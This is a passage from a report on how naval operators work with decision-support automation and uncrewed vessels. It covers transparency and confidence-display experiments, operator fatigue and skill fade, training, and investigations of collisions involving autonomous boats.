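Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments on a similar task, designed with advice from Australian defence scientists. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should search an area. They weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain along its route. Software called the Recommender suggests which vehicle to send.

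In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. They had 25 seconds per mission, and the Recommender was wrong in a quarter of them. With low transparency, the display showed how much importance the Recommender gave to each factor. With high transparency, the display also included bar graphs of the Recommender's calculations. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol, which a careful participant could notice by comparing the graph with the map.

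With high transparency, participants accepted about 91% of the good advice, up from 86%. This was a medium-sized improvement, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.57 to 0.70. Participants rejected 73% of the bad advice, compared with 72%, but this difference was not significant.

Accepting more good advice could simply mean accepting more of everything, so the researchers also calculated how well participants told good advice from bad:

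d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of good advice accepted, F is the share of bad advice accepted, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepted good and bad advice equally often would score zero. The average score rose from 1.81 to 2.15, a small to medium effect (*d* of 0.32 to 0.39). Participants became better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree with the advice.

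Over 100 missions, these rates amount to about four more correct choices, nearly all from accepting good advice. The gain also looks smaller when compared with the practice missions, in which participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time without help. They did no better than that with the low-transparency display. The Recommender alone was right only 75% of the time, less often than participants working without it.

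Participants in the study by Mercado and colleagues rejected more bad advice but these students did not, possibly because the errors had different sources. In the earlier study, the agent's stated reasons were accurate, and participants had other information that counted against the plan. The Australian students had to find a mistake inside a plausible-looking calculation, which is harder. A navy will encounter both kinds of error.

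Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe two other experiments by the same group. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and colleagues, more transparency made participants worse at rejecting bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants beforehand how reliable the software was. Transparency helped people reject bad advice from software they knew to be less reliable, but not from software they knew to be highly reliable. Participants may have examined the explanation closely only when they expected mistakes.

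Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested recommendations separately from the information that comes with them. They gave 142 students no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations made students' choices faster and more accurate, but made students worse at noticing when the system's information was inaccurate. Removing the recommendations would not be an easy fix, because the additional information significantly improved choices only when students also received a recommendation.

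The table also includes two studies by Wright and colleagues, taken from Bhaskara's review. Participants guided a convoy in one study and planned a route for soldiers in the other.

| Experiment | Effect of more transparency on accuracy | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones | No change | No change |
| Wright and colleagues, convoy | Reasons reduced acceptance of bad advice, but further detail cancelled the gain | No change | No change |
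| Wright and colleagues, soldiers' route | Reasons saved fuel, but adding predictions lost some of the saving | Longer in one of two experiments | Not measured |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Better at accepting good advice only | About a second shorter | Slightly lower |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Better only with recommendations | Shorter | Lower |

Transparency therefore seldom adds time or effort in the laboratory. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that it made people depend more on the automation.

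### From students to naval crews

The students in the 2024 experiment averaged about 20 years old and took part for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. They did one task in a two-hour session. After every mission, they saw whether the software had been right, so they could learn its reliability quickly. A warfare officer, however, may never find out whether a rejected recommendation would have worked.

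Real agents should also make fewer mistakes than the Recommender. This would reduce the total harm, but could make each mistake harder to catch, because an officer has little reason to study a recommendation closely after a long run of good ones. In a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency gave participants no protection when they knew the software was highly reliable.

Experienced officers know far more about the task than students do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite studies with experts in nuclear plant control, soldiers' manoeuvres and ship navigation, which generally found that transparency improved performance. But experts in such work often supervise automation and intervene when necessary, instead of choosing between two plans, and the researchers advise caution where navigators have little time. It is reasonable to expect transparency to help naval crews use good advice,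 but there is much less reason to expect the same percentages or to count on crews catching bad advice.

### Confidence displays

An agent can also display a confidence level with each recommendation. In the same 2024 experiment, 67 of the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had taught them, accurately, that advice with these labels was right 90% and 60% of the time. Overall, these students did no better than those who saw no confidence level.

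They did use the information, accepting more of the good advice when the Recommender was highly confident (91% against 87%) but rejecting less of the bad (64% against 74%). The benefit on missions with good advice roughly cancelled the harm on missions with bad advice. For a navy, the worst case is an agent that is confident and wrong, because seeing its confidence discourages operators from making the check that would have caught the mistake.

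In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe, pilots used software that advised them about ice on their aircraft. They were less likely to follow bad advice when a display showed the software's changing level of confidence. Some pilots rejected the advice whenever confidence was low. This was usually sensible, because such advice was right only 25% of the time, but it meant they also rejected low-confidence advice that was correct.

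Confidence levels help only if they are reliable in the present conditions. A classifier trained on sandy seabeds might report 95% confidence that a boulder is a mine. A better display would also show the local record, for instance "14 of the last 20 contacts at this confidence were mines", so the operator would know that "95%" has meant about 70% in this area.

Operators may not like displays that show uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that showing uncertainty seemed to make an interface less usable, even though operators performed better. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that it did not increase trust further. A navy that chose displays based on officers' preferences could therefore reject one that improved their decisions.

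### Stalled or still calculating

Tate and Cooke report that officers in the Intelligent Ship trials had difficulty telling whether an agent had stalled or was still calculating, and that this affected their trust in the automation and their situation awareness. They give no figures, but the context suggests that both declined.

If the agent is still calculating, the officer may do well to wait, but if it has stalled, the officer has to decide without it. In the missile example, waiting for a stalled agent uses up some of the officer's 35 seconds.

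This is a failure at SAT level 1, and it should be fairly easy to fix. The display could distinguish "answer due in 4 seconds" from "no safe option found" and "no radar data for 8 seconds". From the second message, the officer would know that every option breaks some limit and that a person will have to choose which limit to break. A separate program should check that the agent is still running, since a frozen agent could otherwise leave "calculating" on the screen indefinitely.

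### Explanations that operators can open

Tate and Cooke want operators to be able to "drill down" into a recommendation when they need an explanation. The first screen might show the proposed action, the main reason for it and the main doubt. One button could then open the alternatives that the agent rejected, and another could open the sensor data. The same display could serve both an officer under attack and a planner who has more time.

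The drawback is that the operator has to decide to open the next layer. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of choice in two experiments, the first with 73 students. When students could choose between low and high transparency, they chose high on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the display marked the mission as high-risk. They were no more accurate with the choice than with a fixed display.

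The "risk" was only a larger cut to a cash bonus, so a crew handling real weapons might be more careful. Even so, the result is a good reason to put the most important uncertainty on the first screen, where an operator doesn't have to look for it. The fixed high-transparency display did not improve accuracy in these experiments either, although it made decisions faster. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the results with their earlier work on the same task, high transparency still did better on accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

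### Persuasive explanations

A strong objection to giving operators explanations is that a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The Australian results partly support this. In the 2024 experiment, students who saw the fuller display rated their trust at 2.6 out of 5 on average, up from 2.4, and became more inclined to agree with the Recommender, although it was wrong just as often with both displays.

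Anyone who checked those displays could see the software's errors, and the displays weren't designed to persuade. A language model could write a fluent explanation for a recommendation, even if the explanation had little to do with how the software reached it. An officer would find that explanation much harder to check than a missing rain symbol.

Whether the extra agreement does harm overall depends on the decision. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes officers five percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, good or bad. In 1,000 decisions, they would accept 45 more good recommendations and 5 more bad ones. The extra agreement is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is probably true when officers are choosing which boat should search a bay, but almost certainly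 false when they are deciding whether to fire at what may be an airliner.

Designers can reduce the danger by giving officers something to check. The message "turn to port because this gives the best line of fire" gives an officer only a reason to agree. The agent could instead say "do not turn to port if the depth there is under 8 metres", which the officer can check on the chart. It could also display the best evidence against its own recommendation. Both would give officers like those who tested ACE a basis for refusing a recommendation as well as agreeing to it.

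### Repairing trust

Trust repair means adjusting an operator's trust to a justified level after a failure, which may differ from the earlier level. Suppose an agent mistakes a fishing boat for an attack boat in heavy rain. A message that the fault is "resolved" gives the crew little information about when to trust the agent. If engineers explain that rain clutter caused the mistake and that the agent is still unreliable in such conditions, the crew can trust it less in heavy rain and as much as before in clear weather.

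An apology from the software might make a crew feel better about it without making its next recommendation more accurate. A 2024 model of trust by Carter, Loft and Visser, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite, holds that meaningful communication helps people calibrate trust and that superficial human-like touches do not.

How to restore trust also depends on why it fell. If officers stopped using an agent because they couldn't tell when it had stalled, a clearer display may be enough. If they stopped because it gave bad advice, engineers have to correct the advice and then show that it has improved. A short run of successes is weak evidence of improvement, because an agent that is still wrong 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting 20 recommendations in a row right. The crew would need a longer record, or results from tests ashore, before checking the agent as little as they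 used to.

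## Long watches, sudden takeovers and lost skills

How carefully an operator checks a machine also depends on how long they have been awake, how quiet the watch has been and how recently they last did the job by hand. A watch with one uncrewed vessel might go like this:

| Part of the watch | What the operator does | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Learns the task, the limits, the lost-link plan and any known faults | Has to absorb somebody else's plan, perhaps soon after waking |
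| Launch | Checks the sensors and the link, then guides the vessel clear | Many quick steps, with people working close to a moving hull |
| Monitoring | Watches position, traffic and machinery | Little happens for hours |
| Alert | Works out what is wrong and whether it matters | Comes without warning and may be false |
| Takeover | Steers, or gives the vessel a new plan | Has little time and a narrow view |
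| Handover | Explains the situation to the next operator | A tired person briefs someone who has seen none of it |
| Recovery | Brings the vessel back aboard or alongside | Needs precise control when the operator may be most tired |

An operator supervising an autonomous vessel spends most of the watch monitoring it. If the vessel needs help twice in a 12-hour watch and each intervention takes three minutes, the operator spends six of 720 minutes intervening. Giving the operator more vessels fills the time between interventions, but then more than one vessel will sometimes need help at once.

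The operator also knows less about the vessel than a crew aboard would. A camera with a 60° field of view covers a sixth of the horizon, so a boat coming up from behind goes unnoticed until someone turns the camera or another sensor detects it. An operator aboard a warship feels the warship roll while watching video from a vessel rolling differently. This mismatch can cause nausea, and the roll the operator feels gives no useful information about the remote vessel's motion.

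Some of the strain comes from what the operator sees, and simulator experiments leave this out. Someone who steers an attack boat by video watches the target until the boat explodes. When a boat reaches survivors, its operator may see them fail to climb aboard and be unable to help them. The operator may then go to dinner with shipmates who saw none of it.

### What the Southampton review found

*What factors may influence decision-making* (Lynch, Banks and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how people who work with autonomous machines make decisions, to find lessons for operators of uncrewed ships. It groups the research into seven themes: decision support, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of tasks, accountability and situation awareness.

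According to the review, several problems seen in uncrewed aviation are likely to occur at sea too. Remote pilots cannot feel changes in engine vibration or altitude, which makes faults harder to diagnose. Mariners similarly rely on "ship sense", which comes from the hull's movement and the view outside, and they lose it when they move to a control centre. Remote pilots also report more boredom as monitoring takes up more of their work. Problems during handovers in uncrewed aviation have led to accidents.

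Small losses of information at each handover add up on a long mission. Suppose operators work eight-hour watches for two weeks, which means 42 handovers. Each outgoing operator has a 2% chance of forgetting to mention that one camera fogs up at dawn. If they rely on memory alone, the last operator has only about a 43% chance of knowing about the camera. A written fault log removes most of this risk if people read it.

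Lynch and colleagues also describe a proposal to keep operators involved by having them actively check the weather, engines, communications and the ship's performance. This should help them notice problems early, but on a long passage with no faults, operators can start doing the checks without thinking.

There was little evidence on ships. The reviewers' five searches in late 2020 returned 932 results before they selected any. The search that included the word "maritime" returned only two results from Scopus and none from Web of Science, the two main academic databases they used. Most of the review's warnings about ships are therefore reasonable inferences from evidence on aircraft and cars.

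### Searching for mines after a night awake

Analysts who examine sonar images after an underwater vehicle's search often start tired, because they may already have spent the day launching and monitoring the vehicle. In one of the few recent experiments with trained military personnel, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested how well such analysts work with software when they have had no sleep.

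The team, mostly from the US Naval Health Research Center, recruited 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in the task and analysed data from the 36 who had verifiably stayed awake. Each searched simulated sonar records, without caffeine, at about 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. The researchers had added artificial targets to real images of the seabed, including five of the most important type in each session.

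In three of the four sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets and the analyst accepted or rejected each one. The software missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of equipment in service. Each analyst also did one session without the software, at either 07:00 or 18:00 on the first day. The results with the software were as follows:

| Measure | First day | 00:30 | 07:00 next day |
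|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness score (below 70 means a high risk of errors) | 83 to 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Sleepiness, as rated by the analyst (1 to 9) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| How well confidence matched accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

The analysts found as many targets after a night awake as when rested, and the small changes in how often they misjudged the software's cues were not reliable. But they trusted the software less as the night went on, although it behaved the same throughout, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

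A confidence score of 0.75 means there is a 75% chance that an analyst was more confident about a randomly chosen correct detection than about a randomly chosen false alarm. A score of 0.5 would mean that the ratings were no better than chance at telling the two apart. The fall to 0.70 is modest, but commanders use these ratings to choose which vehicles or divers to send to a contact. A tired analyst could therefore find the mine but be more confident about a false alarm, leading the commander to send the team to the wrong object first.

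The experiment can't show whether the software protected the analysts from fatigue, because nobody searched without it while tired. Trained people might have done just as well unaided. Practice may also have hidden some of the harm from fatigue, since the tired sessions always came last, when the analysts had become faster and raised fewer false alarms. When they were rested, the software made no measurable difference, and they found 79% of the main targets with or without it.

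Targets were also more frequent in the task than in much real work. Every simulated record contained ten targets of various types, but Smith and colleagues note that analysts often examine a whole set of real images without finding a threat. Staying attentive is likely to be harder when there may be no target to find.

### When the automation fails

Even an alert operator can lose track of a task that a machine is doing. The standard summary of the evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people's situation awareness and their performance when the automation failed got worse. The harm was most likely once the machine selected actions rather than only analysing information.

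Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this pattern holds in complex workplaces and question the meta-analysis's method. The meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A ranking shows which result was better but not by how much, so a slight loss of awareness can count the same as a severe one. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

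Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, which also ran the Recommender transparency experiments, has tested the pattern on a simulated submarine task. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group has supported related work, including a 2024 project worth A$203,540, according to UWA's *Submarine Command and Control Human-Automation Teaming*.

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues had participants track other vessels, classify them, mark each one's closest point of approach and dive when necessary. One group had no automation, a second received recommendations from software, and a third had software that carried out the actions itself. Late in the task, the software began to recommend or carry out wrong classifications.

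Recommendations improved performance on the automated tasks and reduced workload, but participants did worse on the task they still had to do unaided. Software that acted by itself also reduced workload, without harming performance on the unaided task or lowering situation awareness. Participants who used it could still do the work manually as well as people who had never had help. But they were less likely than the recommendation group to notice that the software had failed, and immediately after the failure they classified less accurately than people without automation.

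Three earlier experiments by Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft (2017) used a similar task, with software that collected and analysed information but made no decisions. Leaving the software on throughout improved performance and reduced workload, but lowered situation awareness. As in the later study, participants did not do significantly worse when they had to return to manual work.

These results seem to contradict the meta-analysis, but the participants had learned the task for the experiment and were still in practice when they needed it. A sailor who last did the job by hand six months ago may do much worse. Difficulty noticing problems is more likely to carry over to a ship. In the earlier experiment with four simulated aircraft, the longest waits also came from problems the operator hadn't noticed.

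Two other experiments suggest that leaving one step to a person can help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots tracked, monitored and attacked targets. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target, then released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot made the decision to release it. Pilots responded faster to the separate monitoring task under partial automation, even though they also did more of the targeting.

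In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, 38 participants identified targets more accurately when agents marked the targets and the participants either approved each mark or could veto it than when they did the task by hand. A navy may therefore be able to keep human approval and most of the benefit of automation, if there is time for a person to approve.

Operators may also need time after taking the controls before they can use them well. Drivers who take over from an automated car need another 15 to 25 seconds before they drive normally again. A remote operator may be able to send a steering order within seconds, but that first order could be wrong.

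### How skills fade

Experiments that last an hour or a day can't measure the loss of skill over months, but the loss of practice is easy to estimate. If five operators share ten boat recoveries a month equally, each steers two by hand. If software takes over nine of the ten, each operator steers one about every five months. The remaining recoveries will probably be those in the roughest water, so operators will face the hardest ones with little recent practice.

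Frizell and Weir cite this loss of practice as one argument against making a warship's crew the backup for automation that normally runs alone. Practice can also fade gradually in tasks that nobody thinks of as autonomous. Kiome Pope describes how a submarine's modern optronics mast, which replaces the traditional periscope with electronic sensors, can record the whole horizon in a few seconds. The shorter exposure makes the submarine harder to detect. The operator starts the sweep and then needs to intervene only if there is an error. An operator who has seldom searched the horizon by hand may find such an error harder to recognise.

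Officers can lose judgement the same way they lose manual skill. A commander who has approved 200 routes proposed by software may not have planned any. If the software fails, the commander will need to know which shoals, tides and shipping lanes to consider before comparing routes.

### Keeping operators ready

The simplest remedy is to return some work to people at regular intervals, for example through manual control in peacetime, as Tate and Cooke suggest. The results from pilots who kept control of weapon release give some support for keeping people actively involved, but those pilots had control throughout, so the experiment didn't test occasional practice. People practising manual control may steer less efficiently than the software or damage a boat during recovery, so crews could rehearse the riskiest tasks in a simulator and do the easier ones at sea.

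Another option is adaptive automation. Chen, Visser and colleagues tested a version that switched on when the task became busy and off when it became quiet. It improved neither performance nor workload compared with no automation, and it lowered situation awareness. Participants who switched the software on and off themselves had moderate benefits, but their situation awareness also fell. Software designed to help with a different part of the work might do better.

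Software could instead give an operator more to do when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that used brain signals to do this. While controllers were alert, the system accepted incoming aircraft and resolved conflicts automatically. If their vigilance fell, they had to do both by hand. The system then highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles (12 seconds at 450 knots) since they last looked at it.

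A vessel's console could use the same highlighting without measuring brain signals. A boat at 20 knots travels 1.5 miles in four and a half minutes, so the console could mark any boat the operator hadn't looked at for that long. Returning manual tasks to a drowsy operator is riskier, because it gives them more chances to make a mistake when they are least alert. It would be safer to start with a harmless task, such as confirming each vessel's fuel state, before giving back collision avoidance.

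### Measuring the operator

Both kinds of adaptive automation need to detect when an operator is struggling. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, estimates mental workload by combining physiological measurements with what operators do, and uses the estimate to trigger assistance. Behaviour helps in interpreting the physiological measurements. A fast heartbeat could mean overload, excitement or a recent climb up a ladder, but overload is more likely if the operator has also stopped answering routine messages.

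In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) used simulated air traffic control to examine whether workload, fatigue and trust could predict how well a person would resume a task if the automation failed. They conclude that future systems may be able to detect a vulnerable operator before the automation fails. This would be more useful than waiting for mistakes, because someone monitoring a quiet vessel may have no chance to make one until an emergency.

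The sonar experiment shows why such measurements need careful use. The analysts' alertness scores came from a model of sleep and body rhythms and from wristbands that recorded movement. The scores averaged below 70 in both the night-time and next-morning sessions, so a commander who removed everyone below 70 would have sent away many analysts who were still finding targets as well as before. But checking only how well the analysts found targets would not have revealed that they had become worse at judging their own accuracy.

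A drowsiness monitor also gives many false warnings when drowsiness is rare, just as mine detection does when mines are rare. Suppose a monitor checks an operator every minute of an eight-hour watch, and the operator is drowsy for 10 of the 480 minutes. If the monitor recognises 90% of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it gives 9 correct warnings and about 24 false ones. Waiting for several warnings in a row before acting would remove many of the false ones but delay the response.

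Much of this research also uses short, busy tasks. *One size does not fit all*, a 2025 study that classified people's mental states from physiological measurements, used a US Army simulator with four tasks, five-minute trials and no automation. That is a reasonable way to study workload, but it does not test people in the fifth hour of an uneventful watch.

A navy would also have to decide who may see the data. Sailors who expect a poor score to affect their promotion have a reason to take the sensor off or hide their tiredness. Showing the score only to the operator and the watch supervisor, and deleting it afterwards, would make the monitoring less threatening.

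### Drills and shorter watches

Takeover drills are cheap compared with brain sensors. A supervisor could replay a recorded encounter on the operator's console once per watch and measure how long the operator takes to notice the danger, understand it and choose an action. The replay has to be clearly separate from the live controls, or the operator might send a real vessel an order meant for a simulated one. Another operator would have to monitor the live vessel during the drill.

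The main weakness of participants in the submarine experiments was failing to notice wrong actions, so crews practise the easier part of the job when a drill begins with a loud alarm. The experiments did not test drills, but they suggest that some should begin with a plausible error and no alarm, such as a contact moving at 35 knots that the software has classified as a fishing boat.

Limits on watch length deal with fatigue more directly, but they require more people. Staffing one post around the clock takes two people with 12-hour watches and three with eight-hour watches, not counting leave or illness. Two people can also alternate six-hour watches, but then neither gets a break long enough for eight hours of unbroken sleep. Eight-hour watches mean 21 handovers a week, compared with 14 with 12-hour watches, so a navy that shortens its watches should also improve its handovers.

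Smith and colleagues did not compare watch lengths, so their results don't show where to set a limit. They do suggest a safeguard for mine hunting that takes less work than a second full search. After a tired analyst finishes the search, a rested one could review the contacts and their confidence ratings before the commander sends a vehicle or a diver. This would protect the judgement that fatigue seemed to harm, but nobody would recheck the images for targets that the first analyst missed.

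### New trades

A navy can staff this work by retraining mariners or by creating a separate trade. In 2024 the US Navy created a trade called robotics warfare specialist for enlisted sailors who operate and maintain uncrewed systems. These sailors ran the drone boats at BALTOPS and operated Seahawk in training.

A permanent trade lets people build on their experience instead of returning to unrelated work after one posting. But a specialist who joins it directly may never have stood a watch on a ship's bridge, and may lack the ship sense that helps a mariner recognise when a boat is about to get into trouble. Time at sea in crewed ships would help, but would take specialists away from the systems they are learning.

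Australia's naval hydrographers, who survey the seabed, have traditionally been mariners who collected data from survey ships. Under the navy's plans, they would instead prepare missions for autonomous vehicles, supervise them remotely and check the AI analysis of the results. This work requires knowledge of robotics and data analysis, and some people who joined to go to sea may not want to do it.

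The Australian navy retired its four small survey vessels in 2021 and 2023 and one of its two larger survey ships in 2024. It now uses small deployable teams for military surveys and relies on private companies for much of the national charting. But Australia has cancelled the project that was meant to supply more advanced autonomous survey and minehunting equipment. Hydrographers could therefore lose practice in surveying from ships while getting little experience with the systems that were supposed to replace them.

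The shortage of suitable people extends beyond navies. BMT (2026), the consultancy behind Frizell and Weir's paper, says too few people understand both seafaring and autonomy engineering, which can lead to unrealistic plans for using the technology. Mariners and marine engineers have recognised qualifications and career paths that took decades to develop, but there is no equivalent for autonomous systems. BMT adds that developers and operators can disagree about acceptable risk, which can make it harder to demonstrate safety to regulators, assure a system's performance and manage data security.

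BMT gives no figures for the shortage, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem because the article advertises BMT's own introductory course. Its description is still plausible. An engineer may regard a 30-second restart of the navigation software as a minor fault, while a mariner will want to know whether the vessel could be in a shipping lane at the time. Somebody who understands both jobs can spot the disagreement before the vessel goes to sea.

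### Training people and agents together

Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, used interviews with operators to develop principles for design and training. The principles address operators' need to form accurate expectations of the automation, supervise it, make sense of digital information, and handle faults and recover the vessel. Operators would therefore have to learn what the vessel is likely to do next and how it behaves when something breaks, as well as the console controls that an ordinary course might teach.

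Lynch also developed a set of behavioural markers, actions that an instructor can observe and assess, for both the people and the machines in a team. They include communication, backing each other up, adapting to change and monitoring performance. In "closed-loop" communication, for example, the receiver confirms a message and the sender checks that the receiver has understood it. An instructor could assess whether an operator challenged a doubtful alert and whether the software confirmed the operator's order. If operators repeatedly fail because the software gives no confirmation, the navy should change the software instead of retraining them.

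Tate and Cooke similarly argue that warship operators should train alongside their agents to learn the agents' limits. Dstl's own trials illustrate the need, since the officers' lack of practice with the agents made the results hard to interpret.

Joint training can also improve the agents. If officers in a simulator keep rejecting a recommended turn because it blocks a helicopter's approach, engineers can add that limit to the agent before the ship deploys. The crew must then train with the corrected version, because what they expect from the agent may no longer be right. If engineers update an agent every three months and the crew needs two days to relearn it, retraining takes eight days a year for that agent alone. Engineers therefore have good reason to group updates and avoid unnecessary changes during a deployment.

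After a simulator exercise, an instructor can also replay the attack with the recommendation that the officer rejected and show whether it would have stopped the missile, which crews rarely learn at sea. Instructors can include cases where the agent gives a wrong recommendation with high confidence, so that officers experience one before a real attack.

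## Accidents in which people and automation shared control

Most of the evidence on how people and automation fail together comes from simulators and short trials. Accidents provide evidence from real vessels, but outsiders can learn from them only if somebody kept good records and published them. Official investigations covered the collisions in Baltimore and on Lake Erie, and the accidents involving the three crewed warships below. Most of the detail about two US Navy tests off California comes from unnamed sources.

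### A test in Baltimore

On 7 August 2024, the 16-foot autonomous vessel VICAR 602 hit a local club's 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water moments before the collision, which destroyed the scull. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off, and a reduced crew was watching from a separate boat just north of the collision site.

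The US Coast Guard identified five contributing factors. Other operators can learn most from how the test replaced one safeguard with another. With the anti-collision system off, the observers were the main protection for anyone in the vessel's path. They had to see the scull, realise that the vessel would hit it, and stop the vessel in time. If the vessel was doing 20 knots and the observers took eight seconds to react, it would have travelled about 80 metres before it began to slow. The rower was badly placed to help because scullers face backwards.

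Engineers can have good reasons to switch off collision avoidance, such as measuring how tightly a hull turns, when the boat may need to hold a course that the software would change. But they then need either a replacement that works as fast as the disabled system or a way to keep other people out of the area. A small crew watching from one side cannot provide either very well on a river used by a rowing club.

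The case may have a defence link. BlackSea Technologies builds the GARC, the 16-foot drone boat that Division 32 used in its exercises. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) places the company's headquarters and factory in Baltimore. The matching length and location are only circumstantial evidence that VICAR 602 was a GARC or that the test was for the Navy.

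### A civilian vessel on Lake Erie

Three days later, a motor yacht ran over an uncrewed NOAA vessel about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The vessel's mission was civilian. NOAA told WTOL that researchers planned to use it to collect water samples and monitor harmful algae (*NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report, MIR-26-32, in October 2026.

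The vessel was a SeaTrac SP-48, a 15.7-foot craft shaped like a surfboard. It was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned automatically to preset waypoints whenever it drifted beyond a 150-foot radius. A pilot was monitoring it from home with the vessel's navigational cameras and video recording turned off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The vessel could not assess or avoid traffic, so it was automated rather than autonomous. Its automation seems to have worked as designed until the yacht hit it.

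At about 19:12 the 45-foot yacht approached at roughly 20 knots. The impact made it heel sharply and threw its skipper to the deck. He had minor injuries but got up and stopped the engines. The yacht needed about $100,000 in repairs, and the SP-48, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

The skipper had 60 years of boating experience but little chance of spotting the SP-48. Only about a foot of its hull was above the surface, and the waves were about three feet high. Its fibreglass hull would probably have returned a weak radar echo, and the vessel had no horn or other audible warning. If the skipper had glimpsed it between waves at 100 metres, he would have had about ten seconds to turn.

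An AIS receiver would have shown the SP-48's position, but the yacht had none in use. Its radar and chart plotter were also off, which was legal for a boat of its size. Broadcasting a position protects an uncrewed vessel only from boats equipped to receive it, and many recreational boats are not. The pilot could confirm on a display that the SP-48 was inside its circle but, with the cameras off, could not see an approaching boat that was not broadcasting its position.

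The investigators concluded that the SP-48 was hard to perceive and that it lacked a proper lookout because it was inadequately monitored. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) quotes their finding that the SP-48 "could not take appropriate action to avoid a collision". The investigators also found that NOAA had not properly assessed the risk of working among the area's traffic.

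*Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) lists all six of the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB recommended that NOAA make sure other boaters can perceive its vessels, test whether they can, and match its monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 more visible. It also asked the Coast Guard, which had left its own draft policies unpublished for years, to write national safety standards for uncrewed vessels and then put them into regulations.

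The recommendation on monitoring addresses a weakness in autonomy labels. A capable navigation system doesn't make a vessel safer in a mode that doesn't use it, so operators should decide how closely to watch based on the mode. Closer monitoring might still not have prevented this collision, because a pilot who noticed the yacht ten seconds away could hardly have moved a small research vessel clear. The recommendations on visibility may therefore matter more.

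A crew transfer vessel, which carries technicians to turbines, was heading into sun glare near a wind farm when it hit and sank a low-lying USV. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, an account from a confidential incident reporting programme, names the bridge team's loss of situation awareness as the primary cause. It also raises concerns about whether the team was using radar and AIS effectively, and recommends slowing down in such glare.

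The two conclusions are compatible. A professional crew that regularly works around a wind farm can reasonably be expected to use its instruments, but the law did not require the Lake Erie skipper to have them on. A navy that operates small, low vessels near a coast should still plan for boats like the yacht, because their skippers won't have read a notice about the operation and won't have a second person watching a radar.

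### Two accidents in US Navy tests

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out to sea from a marina near the naval base at Port Hueneme, California. The drones had their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that quotes Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. One drone then started its engine, accelerated past its support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

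A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause in the activity to review safety, and added new procedures. It did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a human or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy's statement doesn't support that.

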